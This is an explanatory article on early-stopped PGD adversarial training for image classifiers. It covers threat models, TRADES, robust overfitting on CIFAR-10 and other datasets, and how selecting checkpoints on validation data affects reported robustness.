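# Early-stopped PGD adversarial training as a baseline for judging robustness methods

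## Adversarial training and the gains claimed for it by 2019

Early-stopped PGD adversarial training is a method of training image classifiers to withstand small, deliberate changes to their inputs. The classifier learns from images that an attack has altered, and the researcher keeps the saved copy of the network that does best on held-out images instead of the last one. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) showed in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* that this simple method matched the best results of more elaborate ones. It has since become a baseline that a new method should beat before anyone credits it with an improvement. Their result challenged a widely held account of how the field had advanced up to 2019.

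### Adversarial examples and threat models

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a classifier give the wrong answer. The standard illustration shows two pictures of a panda that look identical to a person, but a network labels the first correctly and the second as something else. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) repeats this illustration. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) and found that the altered images often fooled other networks too, even ones trained on different data.

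A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that neural networks have this weakness because they behave largely linearly, so thousands of tiny input shifts, each in the harmful direction, add up to a large change in the output. They used this explanation to derive a fast one-step attack. Adding the examples it generated to the training data, an early form of adversarial training, lowered a network's test error on handwritten digits.

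Ordinary training gives no protection against adversarial attacks. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, includes one ordinarily trained network for reference, which classifies 94.78% of unaltered test images correctly but 0.0% under attack.

Those percentages are for CIFAR-10, the dataset used for most of the results in this field. It contains 60,000 colour photographs in ten classes, such as frogs and trucks, with 10,000 set aside for testing. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers in total.

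Before anyone can measure robustness, "slightly" needs a definition. A threat model supplies it by fixing the set of changes the attacker may make. Write δ for the perturbation, the array of 3,072 numbers that the attacker adds to an image. The ℓ∞ threat model ("ell-infinity") caps the largest single change:

$$\max_i |\delta_i| \le \varepsilon$$

The ℓ2 threat model caps the overall length of the perturbation instead:

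$$\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2} \le \varepsilon$$

On CIFAR-10, the usual limits are 8/255 for ℓ∞ attacks and 128/255 for ℓ2 attacks. Colour values are scaled from 0 to 1, so 1/255 is one brightness level of an ordinary digital image. An ℓ∞ attacker can change every value by up to 8 levels. The ℓ2 limit applies to the image as a whole, so an attacker can change a single value by up to 128 levels, or all of them equally by only about 2.3.

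These limits are rough conventions for what "looks the same to a person", and a poorly chosen limit can be meaningless. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues pointed out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) that an attacker who may shift every pixel by more than half its range can turn any image into the same uniform grey, so no classifier could tell the images apart.

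### Training against the worst case

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss small. The loss is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. Mądry and colleagues replaced the loss on each image with the highest loss that any permitted perturbation can cause:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big]$$

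Here x is an image, y its correct label, f the network and S the set of perturbations that the threat model permits. The inner maximisation is an attack on the current network, and the outer minimisation is training. Part of the formula's appeal is its guarantee that no permitted perturbation could fool the network if the value got close to zero. But nobody can solve the inner maximisation exactly for a network of useful size, so in practice researchers use an approximate attack instead.

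That attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It starts from a random perturbation inside the permitted set and repeats one update:

$$\delta^{(t+1)} = \mathrm{clip}_{[-\varepsilon,\,\varepsilon]}\Big(\delta^{(t)} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_{\delta} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta^{(t)}),\, y\big)\Big)$$

The gradient gives the direction in which a small change to each of the 3,072 values raises the loss. Taking only its sign makes every value move by the same step α. The clip then returns any value that has passed the limit to that limit. Goodfellow and colleagues' attack takes a single such step, of size ε, from the unaltered image.

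One colour value is enough to follow the arithmetic. Let it stand at 100 on the 0–255 scale, and use the settings of Rice and colleagues: limit 8/255, step 2/255, ten steps (PGD-10). Suppose the random start is −3 and the gradient is positive at every step except the eighth. In units of 1/255:

| Step | Sign of gradient | Perturbation before clipping | Perturbation after clipping | Colour value |
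|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | −3 | 97 |
| 1 | + | −1 | −1 | 99 |
| 2 | + | 1 | 1 | 101 |
| 3 | + | 3 | 3 | 103 |
| 4 | + | 5 | 5 | 105 |
| 5 | + | 7 | 7 | 107 |
| 6 | + | 9 | 8 | 108 |
| 7 | + | 10 | 8 | 108 |
| 8 | − | 6 | 6 | 106 |
| 9 | + | 8 | 8 | 108 |
| 10 | + | 10 | 8 | 108 |

The gradient's sign can flip partway, as it does at step 8, because the other 3,071 values are changing at the same time and the loss depends on all of them. Eight steps of 2 cross the whole interval from −8 to +8, which leaves a couple of steps for such corrections. A second clip keeps the colour value between 0 and 255, so a value of 250 can rise by only 5. For ℓ2 attacks, each step follows the gradient scaled to a fixed length, and the projection shrinks the whole perturbation whenever it exceeds the allowed length.

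For each batch of training images, PGD computes the perturbations, and then an ordinary gradient step adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images with their correct labels. A ten-step attack adds ten forward and backward passes to every weight update, so a run takes roughly eleven times as much computation as ordinary training.

Each weight update changes the network that the attack has just been run against, so it isn't obvious that this procedure makes progress on the min-max problem. Mądry and colleagues appealed to Danskin's theorem. Under its conditions, the gradient of the loss at an exact solution of the inner problem gives a direction that lowers the outer objective. These conditions don't hold in practice, because real networks aren't smooth and PGD finds only approximate maxima, but the loss on perturbed training images still fell steadily in the experiments.

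The researchers had better evidence for choosing PGD over the one-step attack, which takes less computation. At the larger perturbation limits, networks trained on one-step examples overfitted to those examples and showed no robustness against PGD. When the researchers ran PGD on the same image from 100,000 random starting points, the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. From their experiments, they conjectured that a network robust to PGD would resist any attack that relies only on gradients, but they granted that isolated, much worse perturbations might exist where PGD doesn't find them.

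### Why measured robustness is an upper estimate

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under a named attack. True robust accuracy is the share for which no permitted perturbation causes an error, but an attack tries only a few of the possible perturbations. An image counts as robust if the attack fails on it, even though another permitted perturbation might have succeeded. Measured robust accuracy can therefore be higher than the true figure but never lower.

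In the public contest *cifar10 challenge*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) invited other researchers to attack a CIFAR-10 network that they had trained with PGD, and later released its weights. The network's measured robust accuracy fell as the attacks improved, although its weights did not change. It was 55.55% under the one-step attack, 47.04% under twenty steps of PGD, 45.21% under ten random restarts of the same PGD attack, and 44.71% under a different attack in August 2018. RobustBench now lists it at 44.04% under AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble of four attacks from 2020.

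That drop is small by the standards of the time. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) lists five other CIFAR-10 defences whose robust accuracy fell to 15% or less under stronger attacks, including two that fell to zero. Those defences masked their gradients, which left gradient-based attacks without a useful direction to follow but did not remove the adversarial examples, so better attacks could still find them. Plain PGD training held up against stronger attacks, which is a large part of why later work used it as a baseline. Robust accuracies measured with different attacks are therefore not comparable, and a comparison under one weak attack can favour whichever method happens to obstruct that attack.

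The network matters as well as the attack. Most of this work uses residual networks (ResNets), in which each block of layers adds its output to its input, making deep networks easier to train. The smaller experiments tend to use a pre-activation ResNet-18, which has 18 layers. The larger ones use Wide ResNets, which have many more channels per layer. Their names give depth and then width, so WRN-28-10 has 28 layers and ten times the basic width. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (Gowal, Qin and colleagues, 2020) lists 36 million parameters for WRN-28-10, 186 million for WRN-34-20 and 267 million for WRN-70-16.

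Network size matters more for robustness than one might expect from ordinary classification. Mądry and colleagues found that small networks trained against PGD could fail outright, predicting the same class for every image, while wider ones fitted the perturbed images increasingly well. Their main CIFAR-10 network, listed in later tables as WRN-34-10, was ten times wider than their standard ResNet. In their paper it reached 87.3% accuracy on clean images and 45.8% under 20-step PGD. The same architecture reached 95.2% clean accuracy with ordinary training, so adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by about eight points.

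### TRADES and its penalty

That drawback is the starting point of TRADES, a training method Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2019. They split a network's errors under attack into two groups: images it misclassifies even without an attack, and images it classifies correctly but that lie close enough to a decision boundary for a permitted change to push them across.

Their toy example shows how accuracy and robustness can conflict. The inputs are points on a line, and their labels alternate between two classes in strips of width ε. A classifier that follows the strips is right on every unaltered point, but its robust accuracy is 0% because an attacker who can move a point by up to ε can always push it into a neighbouring strip. A classifier that gives the same answer everywhere scores 50% with or without an attack. No training method can produce a classifier that is best on both measures for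 this problem.

TRADES makes the balance adjustable. In the notation of Gowal and colleagues, its loss on one image is

$$L_{\text{TRADES}} = L\big(f_\theta(x),\, y\big) + \beta \max_{\delta \in S} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, f_\theta(x)\big)$$

The first term is ordinary cross-entropy on the unaltered image, which rewards clean accuracy. The second term is a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D_KL, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. It compares the network's predictions on the perturbed and original images, is zero when they agree, and doesn't use the correct label. The penalty is meant to keep predictions steady throughout the permitted set, which pushes decision boundaries away from the data. The weight β sets how much that steadiness counts relative to clean accuracy.

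Suppose a two-class network gives the correct class a probability of 0.7 on the original image and 0.4 on the perturbed one. The first term is −ln 0.7, or about 0.36, and the divergence is about 0.19. With β = 6, the value used for the headline result, the penalty is 1.15 and makes up most of the total loss of about 1.51. Plain PGD training would use only the perturbed image and its label, for a loss of −ln 0.4, or about 0.92.

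During training, PGD therefore maximizes the divergence instead of the cross-entropy. It starts from the image plus a little random noise, because at the unaltered image the divergence and its gradient are both zero.

Zhang and colleagues checked that β has the effect the theory predicts. On a ResNet-18, raising it from 1 to 5 increased robust accuracy from 44.68% to 50.64% and reduced clean accuracy from 87.01% to 81.72%.

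### The 2019 comparison

The main result came from a WRN-34-10 under a 20-step PGD attack with a step size of 0.003 and a perturbation limit of 0.031, slightly below 8/255. The table compares the TRADES networks with the network that Mądry and colleagues had released.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Plain PGD training (released network) | 87.30% | 47.04% |
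| TRADES, β = 1 | 88.64% | 49.14% |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 84.92% | 56.61% |

Compared with the released PGD-trained network, TRADES with β = 6 lost 2.4 points of clean accuracy and gained 9.6 points of robust accuracy. With β = 1, it improved both. The result also seemed to hold up under the checks that researchers knew to make. Running the attack for 1,000 steps instead of 20 lowered robust accuracy at β = 6 only from 56.61% to 56.43%. The released network did not seem unusually weak for plain PGD training, since one that Zhang and colleagues trained that way for another experiment reached 47.66% robust accuracy and 85.49% clean accuracy. TRADES had also won first place among about 2,000 submissions in the NeurIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge, which used a different dataset and did not let attackers see inside the networks.

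Researchers attributed the 9.6-point gap to a better algorithm. Rice and colleagues wrote that the TRADES figure was "typically viewed as a substantial algorithmic improvement", but argued that plain PGD training reaches the same robustness if one keeps an earlier checkpoint, a copy of the network's weights saved partway through the run.

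## Why the final checkpoint is not the most robust one

In adversarial training, robust accuracy on unseen images peaks partway through the run and then falls, even though the network keeps improving on its training images. Rice and colleagues named this fall robust overfitting. It surprised people used to ordinary image classifiers, which usually keep improving on unseen images even after fitting their training set almost perfectly. That is why the common practice is to train for as long as possible. Many researchers also save the best checkpoint, but in ordinary training it tends to be one of the last.

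### The CIFAR-10 learning curve

An epoch is one pass through the training set, which for CIFAR-10 contains 50,000 images. The learning rate sets how far the weights move at each update. It usually starts high for fast progress and is lowered later so that the weights can settle. In their main experiment, Rice and colleagues trained a Wide ResNet with width factor 10 for 200 epochs. (The paper gives the network's depth as 28, but the released code builds networks of depth 34.) The learning rate started at 0.1 and dropped to a tenth of its value at epoch 100 and again at epoch 150. Both training and testing used PGD-10 attacks with a limit of 8/255.

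Shortly after the first learning rate cut, robust test accuracy jumped to 56.8%, the highest value of the run. It then declined, averaging 48.6% over the last five epochs. Training after the peak took nearly half of the run's computation and lowered robust accuracy by 8.2 points, or about 820 of the 10,000 test images.

The paper's code repository, *robust overfitting* (2020), contains epoch-by-epoch logs. The table below shows one run with the smaller pre-activation ResNet-18, which used a slightly different schedule. It trained for 150 epochs, numbered from zero, with a single learning rate cut from 0.1 to 0.008 at epoch 100.

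| Epoch | Learning rate | Robust accuracy, training images | Robust accuracy, test images | Clean accuracy, test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 19.8% | 26.2% | 37.4% |
| 50 | 0.1 | 45.9% | 46.1% | 71.7% |
| 99 | 0.1 | 47.1% | 46.2% | 73.5% |
| 100 | 0.008 | 53.5% | 52.0% | 80.3% |
| 105 | 0.008 | 58.4% | 53.9% | 81.6% |
| 120 | 0.008 | 62.2% | 51.8% | 83.8% |
| 149 | 0.008 | 65.8% | 49.9% | 83.0% |

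Robust accuracy changes little between epochs 50 and 99 and is about the same on training and test images. (Training accuracy is averaged over each epoch while the weights are still changing, which helps explain why test accuracy is higher at epoch 0.) Cutting the learning rate then raises robust test accuracy by almost six points in a single epoch. Training and test robust accuracy both rise for a few more epochs, then diverge after epoch 105. By the end, robust accuracy is 15.9 points higher on training images than on test images, up from 1.5 points just after the cut.

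Robust test accuracy peaks later when the learning rate drops later. In other runs in *robust overfitting*, drops at epochs 60, 80 and 90 were followed by peaks at epochs 64, 83 and 106, respectively.

Robust test accuracy fluctuates between epochs (in the run above, it rose from 47.8% at epoch 148 to 49.9% one epoch later), so Rice and colleagues averaged the last five epochs to get their final figures. Their best figures are the single highest value of each run, so subtracting the final figure from the best one slightly overstates the fall. But the fall is about eight points, which is too large to be explained by fluctuations of a point or two.

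### Why training loss and clean accuracy hide the fall

The decline in robustness was not visible in training loss or clean test accuracy, the two numbers people routinely check. In the ResNet-18 run, the loss on attacked training images fell from 1.06 at epoch 105 to 0.81 at epoch 149, while clean test accuracy rose by more than a point. The larger network's clean accuracy also rose, from 86.1% at its most robust checkpoint to 86.6% at the end.

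Clean accuracy can rise while robust accuracy falls if more of the correctly classified images end up close to a decision boundary. At the larger network's best checkpoint, about 29% of test images were classified correctly but were close enough to a boundary that PGD made the network misclassify them. At the end of training, about 38% were.

Detecting the fall in robustness requires attacking images outside the training set throughout the run, which takes extra computation. In the ResNet-18 logs, testing on all 10,000 images added roughly 54 seconds to each epoch's 288 seconds of training.

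The loss on attacked test images shows the problem even more clearly than robust accuracy does. Stutz, Hein and Schiele, in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (2021), trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 150 epochs and first cut the learning rate at epoch 60. Shortly afterwards, robust accuracy began to fall and the loss on attacked test images began to rise, eventually to around 4. A classifier that gives each of the ten classes the same probability has a loss of only 2.3 (the natural logarithm of 10). Most of the excess came from images the network misclassified even without an attack, where it had become confident in the wrong answer, but the loss also rose on images it classified correctly.

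### Other datasets and threat models

Rice and colleagues repeated the experiment on three more datasets: SVHN (photographs of house-number digits), CIFAR-100 (small images like those of CIFAR-10, but in 100 classes), and ImageNet (much larger photographs in 1,000 classes). The runs on small images used a pre-activation ResNet-18, except for the ℓ∞ run on CIFAR-10, and the ImageNet runs used a ResNet-50.

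| Dataset | Threat model | Best robust accuracy | Final robust accuracy | Fall in points | Clean accuracy, best → final checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% | 6.6 | 89.8% → 90.0% |
| SVHN | ℓ2, 128/255 | 74.8% | 73.6% | 1.2 | 92.8% → 93.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% | 8.2 | 86.1% → 86.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 128/255 | 71.6% | 68.9% | 2.7 | 88.7% → 89.0% |
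| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% | 6.7 | 52.7% → 54.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ2, 128/255 | 43.2% | 37.5% | 5.7 | 62.5% → 60.1% |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% | 22.8 | 63.0% → 49.5% |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, 3.0 | 37.0% | 5.2% | 31.8 | 59.9% → 36.8% |

Robust accuracy fell in all eight cases, but by very different amounts. The drop was small for SVHN under the ℓ2 attack, but for CIFAR-100 under the ℓ∞ attack it was 6.7 points, almost a quarter of the network's best robust accuracy. The perturbation limit also matters. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) compares ℓ∞ limits of 2, 4, 6 and 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and finds severe robust overfitting at the larger limits but only mild overfitting at 2/255.

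The ImageNet falls are the largest in the table but also the least reliable, because Rice and colleagues continued training two robust networks that other researchers had released instead of training from scratch. They knew that the ℓ2 network had already trained for 100 epochs at a learning rate of 0.1 and at least ten at 0.01, and its robust accuracy changed little until they cut the rate to 0.001. They could not find the training logs for the ℓ∞ network and did not know how long it had trained. Its robust accuracy first rose with further training, from 33.6% to 37.3% at its best checkpoint, and then declined.

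These curves were so noisy that the paper plots them smoothed over ten epochs. The ℓ∞ network's robust accuracy had a standard deviation of almost 9 points over its last five epochs, compared with about half a point or less on the smaller datasets. Clean accuracy also collapsed, by 13.5 and 23.1 points, which did not happen elsewhere. So the two runs show that continued training can badly damage a released robust network, but they are a poor guide to how much robust overfitting a normal ImageNet run would produce. The paper also gives the ℓ2 limit as 76/255, 128/255 and 3 in different places. The training script in *robust overfitting* sets it to 3.0.

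### Five learning-rate schedules

Robust accuracy peaks soon after the learning rate drops, so the abruptness of the drop is an obvious possible cause of the later decline. To test this, Rice and colleagues trained the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with their usual piecewise decay schedule and with four gentler schedules.

| Schedule | Learning rate | Epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Piecewise decay | 0.1, then 0.01 from epoch 100 and 0.001 from epoch 150 | 200 |
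| Multiple decay | Starts at 0.1 and drops by 0.01 every 50 epochs | 500 |
| Linear decay | 0.1 for 100 epochs, a steady decline to 0.01 over the next 50, then 0.01 | 200 |
| Cosine | Follows a cosine curve from 0.1 down to 0 | 200 |
| Cyclic | Rises steadily from 0 to 0.2 over 80 epochs, then declines steadily to 0 | 200 |

Robust overfitting appeared under every learning rate schedule. The more gradual schedules gave smoother robust accuracy curves, but each peaked lower than piecewise decay. A sudden cut in the learning rate produces a large gain before overfitting does much harm, but when the rate declines gradually, the gain is spread over many epochs and overfitting sets in along the way. Most runs reached their best checkpoint well before the end of training. The cyclic schedule reached its best checkpoint close to the end, but extending it to 300 epochs lowered both its best and its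 final robust accuracy.

The cyclic schedule can avoid the fall in robust accuracy if the run has the right length. When Rice and colleagues used it to train for 50 epochs against the one-step attack, the final checkpoint reached 46.8% robust accuracy. The best checkpoint from 200 epochs of piecewise decay, trained against the same attack, reached 46.3%. The network was undertrained if the cyclic run was too short and overfitted if it was too long. A researcher using this schedule still has to decide when to stop, by setting the length of the run instead of choosing a checkpoint within it.

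Tuning the piecewise schedule made little difference. Cutting the learning rate to 0.006 instead of 0.01 at epoch 100 raised peak robust test accuracy from 53.3% to 54.0%, but accuracy still fell afterwards. Starting at a rate of 0.3 instead of 0.1 lowered the peak to 51.3%. According to the log in *robust overfitting*, that run then lost only a little over one point by epoch 149. It also fitted its training images less closely, ending with 57% robust training accuracy, compared with 66% in the run tabulated earlier.

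Robust accuracy can fall without a cut in the learning rate. The SVHN runs started at a rate of 0.01, and their robust accuracy began declining before the first cut, at the ninth epoch in the ℓ2 case. Rice and colleagues suggested that robust overfitting begins once the learning rate is below some threshold, and that the SVHN runs started below it. Stutz and colleagues found robust overfitting under every schedule they tried, including one with a constant rate.

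### Wider networks

As ordinary deep networks grow, their test error often falls, rises for a while, and then falls again once they are large enough to fit their whole training set. This pattern, called double descent, contradicts the classical expectation that networks with more weights overfit more because they can memorise more. It is one reason very large networks are standard. Longer training also lets a network fit its data more closely, but in adversarial training it harms robustness. Rice and colleagues wanted to know whether a larger network would remove that harm.

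In Wide ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 with width factors from 1 to 20, the final checkpoints' robust accuracy followed the double-descent pattern and kept improving beyond a width factor of about 5. The best checkpoints also improved with width. But at every width, the best checkpoint was much more robust than the final one and fitted the attacked training images less closely.

| Width factor | Best robust accuracy | Final robust accuracy | Fall in points |
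|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 56.8% | 48.6% | 8.2 |
| 20 | 58.2% | 51.2% | 7.0 |

Doubling the width roughly quadrupled the number of weights and raised final robust accuracy by 2.6 points. Keeping the narrower network's best checkpoint instead of its last gained 8.2 points without additional training.

Researchers have not settled on a cause, and *Does Order Matter* (2026) lists several explanations. Stutz and colleagues connect the fall in robustness to solutions where small changes in the weights raise the loss sharply. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) attributes it to the network memorising noise in training images it can't learn robustly, because shuffling those images' labels left the fall unchanged.

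### Catastrophic overfitting is a different failure

Catastrophic overfitting has a similar name but is a problem with training against the one-step attack. *Fast is better than free* (2020), an earlier paper by Wong, Rice and Kolter, reports that accuracy under PGD can suddenly drop to 0% in such a run, even on the training images. The network has learned to withstand the weak attack it trains against but has lost its resistance to stronger ones. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) shows an example with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Around epoch 13, accuracy under the one-step attack jumped on both training and test images, while accuracy under PGD-10 collapsed.

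Robust overfitting develops more slowly than catastrophic overfitting, and it occurs even when training and testing use the same strong attack. Running PGD on a small batch of training images is enough to detect catastrophic overfitting, because the network fails on those images as well as on test images. The same check would miss robust overfitting, because robust accuracy on training images continues to rise.

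Robust accuracy can decline during training even when a network avoids catastrophic overfitting. When Rice and colleagues trained against the one-step attack with a step of 10/255, catastrophic overfitting eventually occurred. With a step of 7/255 it did not, but robust accuracy still fell from 46.3% at the best checkpoint to 40.2% at the final one.

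## How a checkpoint is chosen on validation data

Finding the peak in robust accuracy requires images that the network has not trained on. Researchers usually use a validation set, a small part of the training data that is held out and used only to choose the checkpoint. If they chose the checkpoint using the test images, those images would no longer give a fair estimate of performance on new images.

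### The procedure

For CIFAR-10, Rice and colleagues' procedure comes down to five steps:

1. Set aside 1,000 of the 50,000 training images.
2. Train on the other 49,000 with PGD as usual.
3. After each epoch, attack the held-out images with PGD-10 and record the robust accuracy.
4. If it is higher than after every earlier epoch, save the weights in place of the previous saved copy.
5. When the run ends, attack the test images once with the saved weights and report the result.

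The training script in *robust overfitting* follows this list, except that it also attacks the test images after every epoch, which provides the learning curves, and saves a second copy of the weights whenever the test score reaches a new high. A single run therefore yields both the checkpoint chosen on validation data and the one that would have been chosen on test data.

The score in step 3 has to be robust accuracy, because clean accuracy can be highest when robust accuracy is low. One ResNet-18 log in *robust overfitting* covers 110 epochs, numbered from zero, with a learning rate cut at epoch 60. Robust test accuracy peaked at 52.6% at epoch 64. Clean test accuracy peaked at 83.3% at epoch 109, the last one, when robust test accuracy had dropped to 48.1%, its lowest value since the cut.

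A similar problem affects research on detecting computer intrusions. *Where the Numbers Come From* (2026) compares ten trained detectors based on graph neural networks with ten simpler linear ones. The graph networks had a large advantage when checkpoints were chosen by lowest validation loss on benign (attack-free) activity, but the two groups' averages were much closer when the final checkpoints were used. For six of the ten linear detectors, the lowest validation loss had occurred at the first checkpoint.

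A researcher could also choose the checkpoint by its loss on attacked validation images instead of its accuracy. Both criteria pick epoch 64 in the ResNet-18 log, but they don't always agree in ordinary training. In *Don't stop me now*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained networks on CIFAR-10 and a second image dataset. They measured how far the chosen checkpoint's test accuracy fell short of the best in the same run, as a share of that best value. For networks trained with cross-entropy, the 95th percentile of this shortfall was 1.8% when they chose by validation accuracy and 18.3% when they chose by validation cross-entropy. Cross-entropy penalizes confident mistakes heavily, so it can rise while the number of correct answers holds steady or grows.

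### Selecting a checkpoint does not stop the run

The script trains through every scheduled epoch and then goes back to an earlier copy of the weights, so the five steps save no computation despite the name "early stopping". To save computation, a researcher has to add a rule that ends the run. The most common rule, called patience, ends the run once the validation score has gone a fixed number of epochs without a new high, and keeps the best checkpoint so far.

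Patience works poorly when the learning rate stays constant for a long time and then drops. The ResNet-18 log illustrates this, if its test scores stand in for validation scores. Robust accuracy reached 47.1% at epoch 34 and did not exceed that in the next 20 epochs. A patience of 20 would have ended the run after epoch 54, six epochs before the learning rate cut, and missed 5.6 points of robust accuracy. If the count had started only at the cut, the same rule would have found the peak at epoch 64, stopped after epoch 84 and skipped the last 25 epochs.

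Apicella and colleagues measured this effect in ordinary training by applying a patience of 20 to completed runs. On 26 tabular datasets, with cross-entropy training and validation accuracy as the criterion, the 95th percentile of the shortfall rose from 10.4% with selection alone to 19.8% with patience. On the image datasets it rose from 1.8% to 3.0%. A score that ranks existing checkpoints well can still be a poor predictor of whether further training will produce a better one.

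Stopping early saved computation in *Fast is better than free*, where Wong, Rice and Kolter ended training against the one-step attack when catastrophic overfitting appeared. One run took 7.9 minutes instead of 12.4 and kept 38.9% robust accuracy, compared with 0% without stopping. But stopping was less effective than choosing a better attack step, which avoided the collapse and reached 46.1%.

### How much 1,000 images can show

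Rice and colleagues tested validation-based selection on a pre-activation ResNet-18. The checkpoint chosen with 1,000 held-out images had a robust test accuracy of 53.1%, compared with 53.3% for the best checkpoint of the run, which was chosen on the test set. The 0.2-point difference is about 20 of the 10,000 test images. Both checkpoints had a clean accuracy of 81.8%.

Such close agreement is surprising given how imprecise a score on 1,000 images is. If a network's true accuracy under the attack is p and the n images are a random sample, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

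$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With p = 0.53, the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points for 1,000 images and 0.5 points for 10,000. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors each way, so a measured 53% on 1,000 validation images is compatible with true values from roughly 50% to 56%.

A worst-case guarantee based on these errors is weak. *NADS* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning, includes a short proof for validation loss that carries over to accuracy. Let a(t) be the true robust accuracy of checkpoint t and â(t) its validation score, and suppose that no score is wrong by more than ε. If t* has the highest score and t° is truly the best, then

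$$a(t^*) \;\ge\; \hat a(t^*) - \varepsilon \;\ge\; \hat a(t^\circ) - \varepsilon \;\ge\; a(t^\circ) - 2\varepsilon$$

The middle step holds because t* has the highest score, and the other two use the error limit. With an ε of 3 points, the chosen checkpoint could be 6 points less robust than the best. That loss is larger than the 4 points the ResNet-18 run in the earlier table lost by training to the end.

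For the loss to be that large, the validation score would have to be 3 points too high for one checkpoint and 3 points too low for the other. This is unlikely because every checkpoint is tested on the same images. If the 1,000 images happen to be easy, all the scores are too high and the ranking hardly changes. Only images that one checkpoint classifies correctly and the other does not can affect which one scores higher.

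Suppose two checkpoints disagree on 100 of the 1,000 images, with only the first withstanding the attack on 55 and only the second on 45. The first leads by one percentage point, and the standard error of that lead is about √100 / 1,000, or 1.0 point, regardless of how the checkpoints do on the other 900 images. If each checkpoint had been tested on its own random sample of 1,000 images, the standard error would have been 2.2 points.

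A one-point error is still enough to mix up neighbouring checkpoints. In the ResNet-18 log, epochs 63, 64 and 67 are within 0.02 points of each other on the test set, so a validation set of this size could not reliably rank them. Confusing them makes almost no difference to robustness, and a checkpoint four points worse is much easier to tell apart from them. The small loss in Rice and colleagues' experiment is therefore plausible, although it comes from one run with one choice of held-out images.

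### Why the highest score is too high

The validation score used to select a checkpoint usually overestimates its robust accuracy, because picking the highest score favors checkpoints that scored well by chance. Suppose ten checkpoints all have a true robust accuracy of 53.0%, and their validation scores vary independently around it with a standard deviation of 1.0 point. The highest of the ten scores will average about 54.5%, but the selected checkpoint will average 53.0% on fresh images. Step 5 therefore uses different images.

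If the checkpoint is chosen on the test set, no fresh images are left to evaluate it on, and the luck of the selection inflates the published result. With 10,000 images, the standard deviation in the same example falls to about 0.3 points and the inflation falls from 1.5 points to about 0.5. Neighbouring checkpoints also tend to make similar mistakes, which reduces the inflation further. Half a point is small compared with the eight points that can be lost to robust overfitting, but it matters if a new method's reported improvement over an old one is a single point.

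Some of the variation between epochs reflects real differences in robustness. In the ResNet-18 log, robust accuracy fell from 47.1% at epoch 34 to 45.8% at epoch 35 on the same 10,000 images. That drop is too large to attribute to sampling error alone, so the epoch 34 network was probably more robust, and choosing it should also give higher robust accuracy on new images.

Rice and colleagues used the test set to pick the checkpoints behind most of their best figures, including the 56.8% for the Wide ResNet. They acknowledged that this leaks test information and presented the ResNet-18 experiment as evidence that the leak does little harm. The 0.2-point gap supports this, but it doesn't measure the inflation directly, because it may reflect both luck in the score of the checkpoint chosen on the test set and a real difference between the two checkpoints.

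Choosing a checkpoint on the test set can distort results much more in other areas of research. *BiasBed* (2022) tests whether image classifiers rely too heavily on texture, using pictures such as silhouettes and edge drawings. For four training algorithms on three test sets, the best epoch on the test data scored between 1.3 and 12.7 points higher than the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy. The choice also reversed a ranking on edge drawings, where InfoDrop beat pAdaIN by 31.7% to 29.0% when the epoch was chosen on test data but lost by 19.0% to 22.3% when it was chosen on validation data.

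The gaps are probably so large because silhouettes and edge drawings look unlike the validation images. In Rice and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the validation and test images are the same kind of photograph and face the same attack. Some researchers still choose checkpoints on test data. *Where the Numbers Come From* identifies four intrusion-detection systems whose code uses test labels to do so.

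### Size, attack and frequency

A larger validation set gives more precise scores but leaves fewer images for training. *Enhancing Adversarial Training via Reweighting Optimization Trajectory* (2023) varies the validation set size on CIFAR-10 with a pre-activation ResNet-18. The table adds the standard error of a single score at each size.

| Held-out images | Training images left | Standard error of one score | Robust test accuracy, PGD-10 |
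|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 49,000 | 1.6 points | 55.83% |
| 2,000 | 48,000 | 1.1 points | 55.56% |
| 4,000 | 46,000 | 0.8 points | 55.10% |
| 8,000 | 42,000 | 0.6 points | 54.58% |

Robust accuracy fell by 1.25 points as the validation set grew from 1,000 to 8,000 images, while clean accuracy stayed around 84%. The researchers suspected that the smaller training set was the cause. Their method also uses the held-out images to decide how to combine weights from different points in training, so the experiment doesn't test checkpoint selection alone. Still, using more images for training seems to help more than using them to score checkpoints more precisely. The choice of validation images made little difference, with three random draws giving robust accuracies of 52.01%, 52.36% and 52.11% under a different attack.

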